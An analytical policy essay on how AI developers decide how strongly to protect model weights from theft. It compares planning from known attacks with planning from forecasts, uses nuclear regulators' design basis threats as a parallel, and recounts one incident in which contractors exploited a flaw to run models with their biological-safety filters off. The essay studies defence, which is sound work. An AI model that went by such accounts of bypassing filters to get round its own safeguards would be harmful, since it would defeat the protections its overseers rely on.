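### Does security rise when attackers improve?

All three companies decide when to raise security by testing what their own models can do. This makes sense because the harm from a theft depends on what the thief can do with the model. But the chance of a theft depends on the attackers, who can become more capable. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer may need new protections when the threats change, even if its model's abilities have not.

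None of the three companies names a development among attackers that would require it to move up a level. For example, none says what it would do if an open-weight model solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which would suggest that criminals could soon attack hardened networks cheaply.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind come closest through their cyber thresholds. A developer whose model becomes very good at hacking can expect attackers to have something similar before long, so crossing the threshold gives some warning about attackers as well as about the model. This works less well for a developer that is behind its rivals. The criminals who used ARTEX mostly relied on Chinese models, so an American developer could have faced more capable attackers without any change in its own models. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking.

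A company that promises to stop a named class of attacker would, in principle, have to add defences as those attackers improved. Google DeepMind's reference to RAND's levels might be such a promise, but "generally aligned" could also mean adopting RAND's 2024 list without updating it.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also names attackers, and its wording has become harder to apply as AI has improved. In 2025 Anthropic could treat new attack chains built on zero-days as beyond everyone except states and about ten other groups. If AI lets many criminal gangs build them, Anthropic could argue that these gangs are now too capable for the standard to cover. It could also argue that the standard still covers them because they lack state-level resources, in which case Anthropic's defences would have to become much stronger even though the policy hadn't changed. The second reading fits the text better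 but is more expensive to meet.

Anthropic has not promised to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. It says in its roadmap that it will adapt its defences as attacks evolve and keep them at least as rigorous as they are today, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No company could honestly guarantee that. Still, a promise to keep stopping the same criminals would require Anthropic to keep up with AI-assisted attacks, which its promise to maintain its defences does not.

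Anthropic makes the level of security depend on attackers only in its recommendations for the industry, which it does not commit to following alone. There, the exact level for the most dangerous models depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If the leading countries agreed to such a regime and kept to it, developers covered by it would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If attackers outside it became stronger, developers would need more security. This is the closest any of the three comes to planning around attackers.

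### The case that the plans are too low

Critics of the plans worry most about models that greatly speed up AI research. If a rival could steal such a model as soon as it existed, its developer would lose the lead that might have let it slow down and work on safety. The critics therefore consider SL3 or SL4 too weak. They want developers to do the slow preparation for SL5 now so that they can switch to it quickly when they need it, which is also the purpose of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. The critics don't necessarily want SL5 itself today, since it would slow research and cost a great deal.

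Their case depends heavily on timing. If automated research arrives in early 2027, as Anthropic thinks plausible, and developers can reach SL5 only in 2028 or 2029, the most valuable weights ever made could go a year or more with weaker protection than the task force thinks they need. If AI progress is slower, the same preparations would be ready in time.

The developers' main reply is that one company's security achieves little while its competitors' is weak. This is partly right for weight theft. A state that wants a frontier model can steal it from the least secure company that has one, and a company that slows its own research with strict security may fall behind the others. The argument is weakest for a company with a clear lead, because a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this by promising to delay when it is well ahead, but the promise stops applying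 once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also replies that SL5 is not yet possible, but this relies on a view RAND published two years before RAND proposed SL5 sites for running finished models. Securing a research site remains much harder, but a company can design a building, train staff or ask chipmakers for better hardware without its competitors' agreement. Anthropic's prototype is an example of such preparation.

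Another complaint is that the new policies commit companies to very little. The critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic argues that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, and that it is better to specify what a developer must show and which attackers it must consider. It also says that third parties should ideally judge these arguments. That would answer much of the complaint, but few such judges exist yet.

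Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors', and they warn that this could let all of them weaken their standards together. They also found commitments that companies had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

### What outsiders have been able to check

No public assessment appears to place any leading developer at a particular RAND level. Most of what outsiders know about the defences comes from the developers.

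Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, the median company 18% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are useful for comparing promises, but they cover risk management in general and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Because they measure what companies wrote down, a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly.

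Outside auditors have certified Anthropic's security under several common standards, including ISO 27001, an international one for managing information security. Such certificates show that a company has a working process for finding and treating risks, but they don't show that a skilled criminal group would fail to reach the weights. Anthropic also hired outsiders to audit its early design for ASL-3, and says they suggested important improvements. It has outsiders attack its systems too, which is a better test, but it has not published detailed results. It has some reason not to, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

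Outside reviewers can examine confidential evidence and still publish a frank verdict. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for its review of this claim, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The review did not cover the report's appendix on the security of Anthropic's model weights, which is about two pages long.

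Anthropic's policy does not guarantee such a review for security. It requires a full outside review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at other times. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its defences work. In Europe, the AI Office receives security information from the code's signatories, so it may know considerably more than the public.

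Incidents also provide some evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a digital key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

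Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights or broke into its core networks. The contractors could only send questions to the models, so the incident provides little evidence about how hard the weights would be to copy. But Anthropic's own monitoring did not stop the access during the several weeks it was open, and the people who found the gap worked for a supplier.

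## Should a threat model rest on attacks already seen or on where technology is heading?

The leading developers raise their security when their own models become more dangerous. If they also wanted to raise it when attackers become more capable, they would have to decide whether to wait for a real attack (the demonstrated-capability basis) or act on a forecast (the trend basis). Both bases support defending against stolen passwords, dishonest employees and careless suppliers, since attackers already use all three. They lead to different conclusions about the most expensive defences against states and about what AI will soon let criminals do.

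### The case for planning from known attacks

A forecast can justify almost any defence, because nobody can prove that the attack will never come. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the logic in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. If a consultant claims that no AI company is secure without an isolated network, nobody can refute him, because that would require showing that a company without one is secure. A claim that some set of defences is enough is easier to test, because a single break-in refutes it.

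Herley concludes that security advice can only grow, because any new attack, seen or imagined, can be used to justify adding a defence, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary. Unnecessary defences pile up, and companies have no systematic way to rank them. In his example, someone who followed the usual advice to have a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. Something similar could happen with weights. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security at SL5, and if someone proposed twelve, no evidence could show that the extra four were unnecessary.

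A record of real attacks partly constrains a threat model, because investigators can check whether an attack happened and how it worked. A company can also count how often attackers use each route and spend most on defending the common ones. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating every claim of security as a theory that researchers correct whenever they find a counterexample, and a successful attack is a clear counterexample.

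Planning from the record of past attacks only partly solves Herley's problem. A list of past attacks grows more slowly than a list of possible ones, but it never gets shorter, because an attack that has happened stays on it. One attack also shows only that a route worked somewhere, not that every company has to block it.

There is also an economic argument, that most possible attacks never happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users escape harm each year when so many are easy to attack. They answered that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

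*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) expresses this as a condition that the average gain per attack, counting failures, must be greater than the average cost. Part of the cost is finding the right victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among others. Such a sign is very hard to find. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it, even though doctors have had decades to improve the test.

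Attackers appear to use only a small share of known software flaws. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical flaws reported over about a decade, while a crowdsourced database listed 186 flaws discovered in 2022 that attackers had used. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams explain that developing a way to exploit a flaw has a large fixed cost, so attackers put it off. In a large set of recorded mass attacks, they found that attackers tended to use one flaw per version of a program, preferred easy ones and were slow to take up new ones. A defender who assumes that attackers will use every flaw therefore spends a lot preparing for attacks that never happen.

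### When reacting is good enough

Reacting to attacks can work as well as anticipating them. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, by Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, models a company's systems as a network that an attacker moves through. The more the company spends defending a link, the more it costs the attacker to cross. The defender starts with no knowledge of the weak points and, after each attack, shifts some of its budget towards the links the attacker used. The paper compares this defender with one that knows every weak point but must allocate its budget in advance.

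After enough attacks, an attacker gets almost the same return on his spending against a reactive defender as against a proactive one, and the reactive defender wastes nothing on attacks that don't happen. But this result holds only if no single attack can be catastrophic, the defender can move its budget around without penalty, and the defender sees each attack.

Böhme and Moore (2010) studied a similar choice in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. Their defender faces 25 possible threats and isn't sure which would cost the attacker least to carry out. The attacker always picks the cheapest, and attacks only if it is profitable. The table shows the best number of defences to build at the start.

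| Uncertainty about attackers' costs | Defences built if there is only one chance | Defences built at the start if more can follow | Rounds with an attack if more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can add defences later builds fewer at first and learns where the weak points are from attacks. Some attacks succeed, but with moderate uncertainty this approach raises the return on security spending from about 31% to 53%. A defender who can invest only once and knows very little about the threats does best to build nothing, because it would probably protect the wrong things.

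### Do these arguments apply to model weights?

The economic argument is about criminals who search for victims among millions of people. Herley accepts that defending against every possible attack can be appropriate in "high-assurance settings". *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that putting effort into individual victims is profitable only when their value is visible and concentrated in a few of them. Frontier models meet both conditions. Everybody knows which handful of companies have them, so an attacker can easily find a worthwhile target.

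A state also doesn't need to make money from the theft, since it can use the model itself, whereas a criminal group would have to find a buyer, rent enough chips to run the model or demand a ransom. The economic argument therefore gives some reason to expect few criminal attempts to steal weights, but very little reason to expect few attempts by states.

AI also weakens the argument by making attacks cheaper. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a simple model by Carlini and colleagues from May 2025, in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. If that cost collapses, thousands of niche programs that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking. Much of the evidence that attackers are lazy comes from a time when this work was expensive, so a developer that relies on it is also forecasting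 that attacks will stay expensive.

None of the assumptions that Barth and colleagues make holds for weight theft. A single theft can be catastrophic for the developer, and nobody can undo it. A company can reassign its security staff in a week, but it can't shield a finished building or redesign its chips. The company also may not notice the attack. In Böhme and Moore's example, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000 of a $1 million asset, so the defender can afford to learn from several attacks. They also found that large up-front costs make it worth building more defenses at the start, at least when uncertainty is moderate, and they note that their model ignores the harm that insecurity does to everyone else.

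Their assumptions fit a developer's everyday security much better. Phishing emails, stolen passwords and failed break-ins are common, fairly visible and usually survivable. A developer can learn a lot from them about where attackers are trying to get in, but it can't learn in the same way from thefts of its best model.

### How much does a clean record prove?

There is no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. Statistics can show how far this absence justifies concluding that theft is unlikely.

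Suppose six developers have each held valuable weights for five years without a theft, a total of 30 company-years. If the chance of a theft in one company-year is *p*, the chance of no theft in all 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still produce such a record 5% of the time, which here is 9.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years, gives a similar answer of 3/30, or 10% a year.

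This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. But a clean record of this length can't rule out a risk of nearly 10% a year for each company. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 300 company-years without a theft, or 50 years for the six developers.

The calculation also assumes that every theft is detected. If only 30% are, the 10% bound applies only to detected thefts, and the bound on all thefts is 10% divided by 0.3, or about 33% a year. If only 10% are detected, the bound is close to 100%, so the clean record puts almost no limit on the possible rate of theft.

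Nobody knows the real percentage, but RAND has good reasons to think it is low for state operations. It notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years, and that states have sometimes used new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. It also cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a number the public learned from leaked documents two years later. Weight theft is easy to miss because the original file stays in place, and a government that uses the copy quietly has no reason to tell anyone.

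Late discovery makes the most recent years of the record especially unreliable. If thefts typically took two years to discover, the last two years would appear free of thefts even if some had occurred. In the illustration, that would leave 18 useful company-years and a bound of about 17%, or 56% if only 30% of thefts were ever discovered. The record also averages over years when attackers had weaker tools and the models were worth less, so even a perfect count wouldn't give next year's risk.

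None of this shows that hidden thefts have happened. The claim that a lack of known thefts is a sign of secret ones has the problem Herley described, because no observation could disprove it. A company that released a copy of a frontier model would also risk discovery, since users might recognise its answers, as they did with the leaked Mistral model. The possibility of hidden thefts is mainly a reason to be less certain about the rate of theft, and it doesn't give planners a higher rate to use.

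### When waiting makes a defence late

The other main argument for using trends is that strong defences take a long time to build. Suppose a defence takes three years to build, and attackers will probably have the capability it is meant to stop two years from now. A company that starts today will finish a year late. A company that waits for the first attack will start in two years at the earliest and finish at least three years late. If that attack then goes unnoticed for 15 months, as the SolarWinds operation did, the company will be exposed for more than four years.

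The latest safe time to start is therefore the date when attackers are likely to have the capability, minus the lead time. This argument for starting early is weak for defences that take a year or less, such as the SL3 controls, but much stronger for isolated research sites and new chip designs, since RAND warned that parts of SL5 could take years.

Cryptographers use this reasoning to prepare for quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, but nobody is known to have built one. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test of when to worry. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone has such a computer. If *x* + *y* > *z*, the switch will come too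 late for some of the data.

The first term, how long secrets must last, matters because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. If secrets must last ten years, the switch to new encryption takes five, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in twelve, then 10 + 5 is greater than 12, and messages sent between the second and fifth years will still be sensitive when the spy can read them. Governments acted on this argument even though no one had demonstrated an attack. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for dealing with most of the risk, and in 2024 NIST published its first finished standards for the new encryption.

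Two of Mosca's terms apply to model weights. The switching time *y* becomes the time needed to put a new defence in place, and *z* becomes the time until attackers can defeat the current one. The secrecy period *x* mostly doesn't apply, because a thief usually has to reach the weights while they are still valuable. The exception is a spy who copies encrypted weights, perhaps by tapping the connection between two data centres, and keeps them until he can decrypt them. Even then, weights lose value much faster than diplomatic secrets because open-weight models may match them within a year.

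A developer keeps producing new weights, however, so there will be something worth stealing whenever attackers become capable enough. For weights, the test is therefore whether *y* is greater than *z*. But *z* is much vaguer here than in cryptography. Cryptographers have known since 1994 which calculation a quantum computer would have to perform, whereas nobody can describe as exactly what an attacker would need to defeat a frontier developer's security.

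### How forecasts go wrong

AISI cut its estimated doubling time for AI's cyber time horizon from eight months to 4.7. How much this change mattered to a developer depended on the decision it faced. Suppose an attack becomes practical once the horizon has doubled four times, growing 16-fold. That would take 32 months at the slower rate and about 19 at the faster one. A defence that takes three years to build would be late under either estimate, so the developer should start building it now.

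If the attack needs 64-fold growth, or six doublings, that takes 48 months at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. The company can wait a year before starting if the slower rate holds, but is already eight months late if the faster one does. A more accurate forecast would help a lot in this six-doubling case, but not in the first case.

These examples treat the number of doublings needed as known, but nobody knows it. AISI's trend also doesn't show when it will become easier to evade a good security team, bribe an engineer or tamper with a chip, so for those a developer has to rely on past cases and expert judgement.

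Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's hacking ability would improve, including AISI's own forecast for its Zero Energy range. But forecasts of an opponent's strength can also be far too high. In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles ready by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, it put the number at between 10 and 25.

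Some forecasters benefit from alarming forecasts. A security company sells protection, and an AI developer that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is advertising it too. The field's record is also poor. Herley reports that widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses rested on bad statistics and were wrong by orders of magnitude. The most detailed study of spam estimated that spammers worldwide earned tens of millions of dollars a year in total, while popular accounts described them easily making billions.

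This is a reason to check vendors' claims against other evidence, not to ignore them. AISI, a government body with no model to sell, has also measured rapid progress. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. Developers also have an interest in understating the need for strong security, because SL4 and SL5 would cost them money and slow their research. They gain if everyone believes that their models are powerful and that strong security can wait.

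Overestimating future threats can do real damage. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers a security measure that halves the speed of a company's research while Chinese competitors are close behind. If the company was six months ahead and its rival kept up its usual pace, the lead would be gone in a year, and a measure meant to protect that lead from theft would have helped the rival close it through ordinary research.

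### How military planners deal with uncertain threats

Armed forces have long faced the same problem, because ships and aircraft take years to build and enemies change. Threat-based planning starts with a specific enemy and war, such as a North Korean invasion of South Korea, and works out what forces would win it. The alternative is capabilities-based planning, which the US Department of Defense adopted as a central idea in 2001. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), describes it as preparing for a wide range of challenges under uncertainty, within a budget that forces the planner to choose.

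"Capabilities" has two meanings here. The department's 2001 review emphasised what any adversary might be able to do, since nobody could be sure who the adversary would be, while Davis mostly means what the planner's own forces can do. The two meanings fit together because the planner considers how someone might attack, then builds forces that can cope with many of those attacks. Neither meaning limits the planner to what enemies have already demonstrated.

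Davis begins with a list of 15 possible conflicts, from an invasion of Taiwan to strikes on drug lords. He looks for difficult missions that several of them share, rather than planning a separate force for each, and arrives at seven, such as halting an invasion quickly. Then he sets a measurable requirement. An invading army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day. To stop it within about 100 kilometres, the defender needs its communications, aircraft and other essential parts working almost from the first day, unless it can slow the army down. Davis leaves open how the forces should do this. For example, they could get past enemy air defences by destroying them, using stealth aircraft or firing from a distance.

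A developer could set requirements for weights in the same way, for example that nobody can send out more than 1% of the weights before the security team can stop the transfer. If the model is two terabytes and outgoing transfers are limited to one megabyte per second, the team has about five and a half hours. The requirement is the same whether the attacker used a stolen password, a zero-day or a swarm of AI agents, so it depends much less on forecasting the method. Theft by an employee with a portable drive would need a separate requirement.

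Planners should still think about particular attackers. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) argues that the main fault of the older planning was its reliance on single scenarios, and that its use of threats was less of a problem. A developer can test the same defences against both a repeat of Linwei Ding's theft from Google and a fully automated attack in 2029, and has no good reason to plan for only one of them.

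### Rules that combine the two

RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years. It advises such a company to start on the higher-level measures that take longest while it is still completing the lower levels.

This suggests a mixed rule. A developer would build defences against demonstrated attacks now. For attacks that nobody has demonstrated, it would compare each defence's lead time with a range of plausible forecasts and start early only on the defences that would otherwise be late. It could limit its early spending to designing an isolated site, reserving the land and negotiating with chipmakers, and put off most of the construction until it knew more. That spending would be wasted if the threat never came, but would shorten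 the remaining lead time if the threat did come.

Böhme and Moore's model provides some support for working in stages. When uncertainty is high, the defender in the model gives up if it has to make the whole investment at once, but builds seven defences if it can add more later. A company that thinks it must choose between full SL5 and nothing may likewise choose nothing.

The developer would then need to know when to go further. Herley shows how to make such a decision testable. The claim that attackers will eventually be able to do something can never be proven false, because there is always more time, so it needs a deadline, such as the end of 2028. A developer could name in advance the signals it is looking for, the date by which it expects them, and what it will do whether or not they appear by then. The table gives some possible signals.

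| Signal | Why it matters | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A model defeats a test network that a skilled security team is actively defending | AISI's published ranges have had no such team | Begin building what the company has already designed |
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | Criminals could run it without anyone's permission | Test SL3 defences again, assuming a criminal has an expert team's skills |
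| Investigators confirm that criminals used AI to find and combine several zero-days | So far, only states or attackers who look like them have done this in the known cases | Bring forward SL4 measures that don't rely on software |
| The date passes without any of these | The forecast was probably too fast | Delay or cancel spending that the company has not yet committed |

A signal helps only if it arrives early enough. If construction takes 12 months after the design is ready, the developer needs at least 12 months' warning. The first confirmed theft of a frontier model would be the clearest signal but one of the worst to wait for, especially if the theft went undetected for years.

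Even test results may come too late to prompt work on SL3. If a closed model shows a new hacking ability in a test, criminals may have an open-weight model with a similar ability six months later, while a company that starts work on SL3 only after the test could need up to a year. Developers should therefore have SL3 in place before the next such result, and use signals like these only to decide on SL4 and SL5.

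A mixed rule is also easy to abuse. A developer that doesn't want to spend money can choose signals that will never occur, and a nervous one can list every imaginable defence as something to start early. Publishing the signals and dates would help, because outsiders could then see when the developer had ignored its own rule. Some signals would have to stay secret, since attackers could learn from them what the developer can't yet stop, but an independent reviewer could check those. The developer would still have to judge how strong an attacker it should be able to stop.

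## How have nuclear sites decided how strong an attacker to plan for?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American nuclear power plants, decides how strong an attacker each plant must withstand. It describes that attacker in a document called the design basis threat, and the plant's owner has to show that its guards and barriers can cope. The NRC issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s, so it has had decades to find out how well such a description keeps up with real attackers.

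### From intelligence to a written attacker

*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a non-binding guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how a country can define such a threat. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators first pool what they know about people who might attack a nuclear site. The responsible agency then discards adversaries who could not cause serious harm or have no wish to, and sorts the rest into types, such as terrorists and criminals. Each type gets a believable combination of abilities, because an attacker with the worst feature of every known group would be unrealistic. The agency then adjusts the threat for policy reasons such as cost, adapts it to particular sites and consults the people affected.

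The IAEA warns against removing an adversary from the written description of the threat on the grounds that a site's existing defences would stop them. Once that adversary is no longer listed, the operator may remove those defences. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it limited outgoing connections, concluded that nobody could send out terabytes of weights, and later relaxed the limit to speed up research.

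The finished description of the attackers can be short. The IAEA's model is a table in which officials fill in how many attackers there are, how much money they have, and whether an insider only passes on information or joins in the violence. In the American version, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the attackers have military training, are willing to kill or die, and may arrive in several groups through different entrances. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, have help from an insider, and may use a vehicle bomb on land or water. The number of attackers and the size of the bomb are secret. The regulation also lists "a cyber attack", but does not describe the attacker's skills or tools.

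The IAEA tells countries to start from intelligence about known adversaries, but also to consider credible abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. It suggests that a new site might plan for a stronger attacker than the current assessment supports, because adding defences to a working site can be expensive. That advice suits an AI data centre that is still being designed.

The NRC's staff have relied more on past attacks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes their method in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). To decide whether to include a weapon or tactic, the staff ask which groups have used it, how often, in what sort of country, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant. They left out attackers who enter by air because they found little use of that tactic against fixed sites.

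### The revision after 11 September 2001

Before 2003, the NRC had revised the threat that power plants had to plan for only once. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center was bombed and a vehicle intruded on a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it increased the number of attackers, expanded their weapons and enlarged the bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that the earlier requirements had fallen behind the real threat. The timing of both revisions supports its point.

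The staff studied terrorist cells around the world and chose a number of attackers within the size range of most of them. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to attract attention before it attacked. They also judged that several cells like those of 11 September would not necessarily attack the same plant together. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict this, but stressed how little anyone knew. The staff could draw a range from past attacks, but they still had to judge which part of it applied to an American power plant.

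Plants had until 29 October 2004 to put their new defences in place, a little over three years after the attacks. The industry estimated that it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to consider 12 factors in a further revision. One was attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The NRC issued the resulting regulation in 2007.

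### Did cost decide what to leave out?

In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft of the new threat to the industry and other interested parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | NRC staff's response | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that size was unlikely, and some sites lacked room to keep it far enough away | Reduced it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the smaller bomb |
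| Certain weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Kept it, but let sites reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

The staff had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. Investigators had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain.

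GAO thought the process created the appearance of industry influence, but it did not conclude that the industry had dictated the threat sites had to plan for. NRC officials attributed the staff's changes to further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made a stronger claim, telling Congress that GAO had documented "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*).

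Cost played some part. The NRC asked the industry what the defences would cost, and one commissioner told GAO that he supported including a weapon because he considered the defence affordable. But the staff also relied on evidence, such as how rarely terrorists had used some of the weapons, and nobody has shown that cost alone decided any of the changes.

Considering cost is legitimate and is part of the IAEA's method. The NRC's mistake was to have the same staff assess the threat while negotiating with the industry. Outsiders could not tell whether the NRC had left out a weapon because terrorists were unlikely to use it or because stopping it was too expensive. GAO recommended separating the two jobs and giving the commissioners written criteria for deciding what a private security force can reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC later assigned other staff to collect industry feedback.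 Its officials were less keen on written criteria, which they said would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

This problem is worse for AI developers, because a developer that writes its own threat model also pays for the defences. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders it promised to stop, and outsiders had no independent threat assessment to compare with the new promise.

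### Testing the defences by mock attack

The NRC tests each plant's defenses by sending a trained team to carry out mock attacks. The team has the numbers, weapons and tactics described in the design basis threat, and it tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. Both sides carry laser equipment that records hits. An inspection typically includes three attacks over three days. After 2001, the NRC began testing each site every three years instead of every eight.

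At one site that GAO observed, at least some of the attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises. They may have reached their targets in two of them, but problems with the lasers and other uncertainties made the result unclear. Some guards left outdoor posts covering a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter, because they had already counted as many attackers as the official threat included. In a real attack, one additional attacker could have entered through that gap.

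The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and passed a second inspection. The design basis threat had given inspectors a clear standard for failing the site, but the guards had also learned from it when to stop looking. A developer that hires people to attack its systems could reduce this problem by sometimes letting them exceed the official threat. The NRC approved a voluntary test of this kind for plants that had clearly beaten the first two attacks.

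The exercises were also more predictable than real attacks. Plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began. AI developers could test more often and with less warning, at least for attacks over a network. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra through AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, while an NRC inspection takes 350 hours of work on site.

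The NRC is now reducing the burden on plants. In April 2026 the commissioners voted for a new inspection programme that uses about half the resources of the previous one. Two months later, the NRC proposed looser security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the real aim was to save owners money. When there has been no attack for a long time, strong defences look wasteful even if the danger has not fallen.

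### When the official attacker keeps changing

Two agencies can start from similar evidence and require different levels of defence. The Department of Energy, some of whose sites store nuclear weapons or weapons material, writes its own design basis threat. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers, but its design basis threat for sabotage included weapons that the NRC had left out. It planned for an even stronger attacker at sites where someone might steal or detonate a nuclear weapon, because the consequences would be far worse.

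The department also revised its definition of the threat more often. It issued a new version in May 2003, a stricter one in October 2004 and another in November 2005, then replaced the whole policy in 2008. GAO reported in April 2004 that the May 2003 version had taken almost two years, partly because officials disagreed about how large a future attack might be and how much money they would have to defend against it. Sites were supposed to meet that version by the end of the 2006 financial year, which GAO considered unrealistic for some of them. The October 2004 version moved the deadline to 2008, and sites had to start planning for it before they had finished preparing for the 2003 version.

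The department responded to the cost partly by reducing the number of places it had to defend. By 2012 it had removed the material that needed the highest protection from Lawrence Livermore, its weapons laboratory in California. A developer can do something similar much more easily by deleting spare copies of the weights.

### Enemies of the United States

Under 10 CFR 50.13, a nuclear plant does not have to defend itself against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The rule dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. In 2003 the NRC did not use it to exclude al-Qaeda from the attackers plants must plan for, but the industry and one commissioner cited it when arguing against including some weapons. The commissioners asked for a legal paper on what makes an attack typical of an enemy state, but never adopted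 criteria.

The government is responsible for attacks beyond the design basis threat. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration works with the NRC on the danger of air attacks, and the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local police help plan the response on the ground. Plants still have to take readily available steps to limit the damage from an air attack. But the NRC's mock attacks do not test outside agencies, so passing one does not show that help would arrive in time.

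The IAEA recommends a similar division, in which the state decides how strong an attacker must be before the government takes on the main responsibility. This is reasonable for a nuclear plant, because a foreign army that attacked one would be starting a war, and private guards could not be expected to stop an army.

The same division would work badly for model weights. Foreign intelligence services steal secrets covertly in peacetime, and they would do much of the work inside a company's own network, which the government does not normally guard. If companies could ignore state attackers, they would have little reason to build the SL4 and SL5 defences that RAND designed to stop such attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard already excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, but no government has publicly agreed to stop those programmes. Exempting AI developers from defending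 against states would make sense only if a named agency took over that duty, with access to the company's systems and a way to test whether the agency could do the job.

### What carries over to model weights

The NRC can use secret intelligence to decide how strong an attacker nuclear plants must plan for. Few AI developers can see such intelligence, and the gap matters even more for weights than for power plants because so many state cyberattacks stay secret. A government agency could define the threat using better information than a company has, and share the details with cleared staff at each developer. But outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the agency had planned for a strong enough attacker, as is already the case with nuclear plants.

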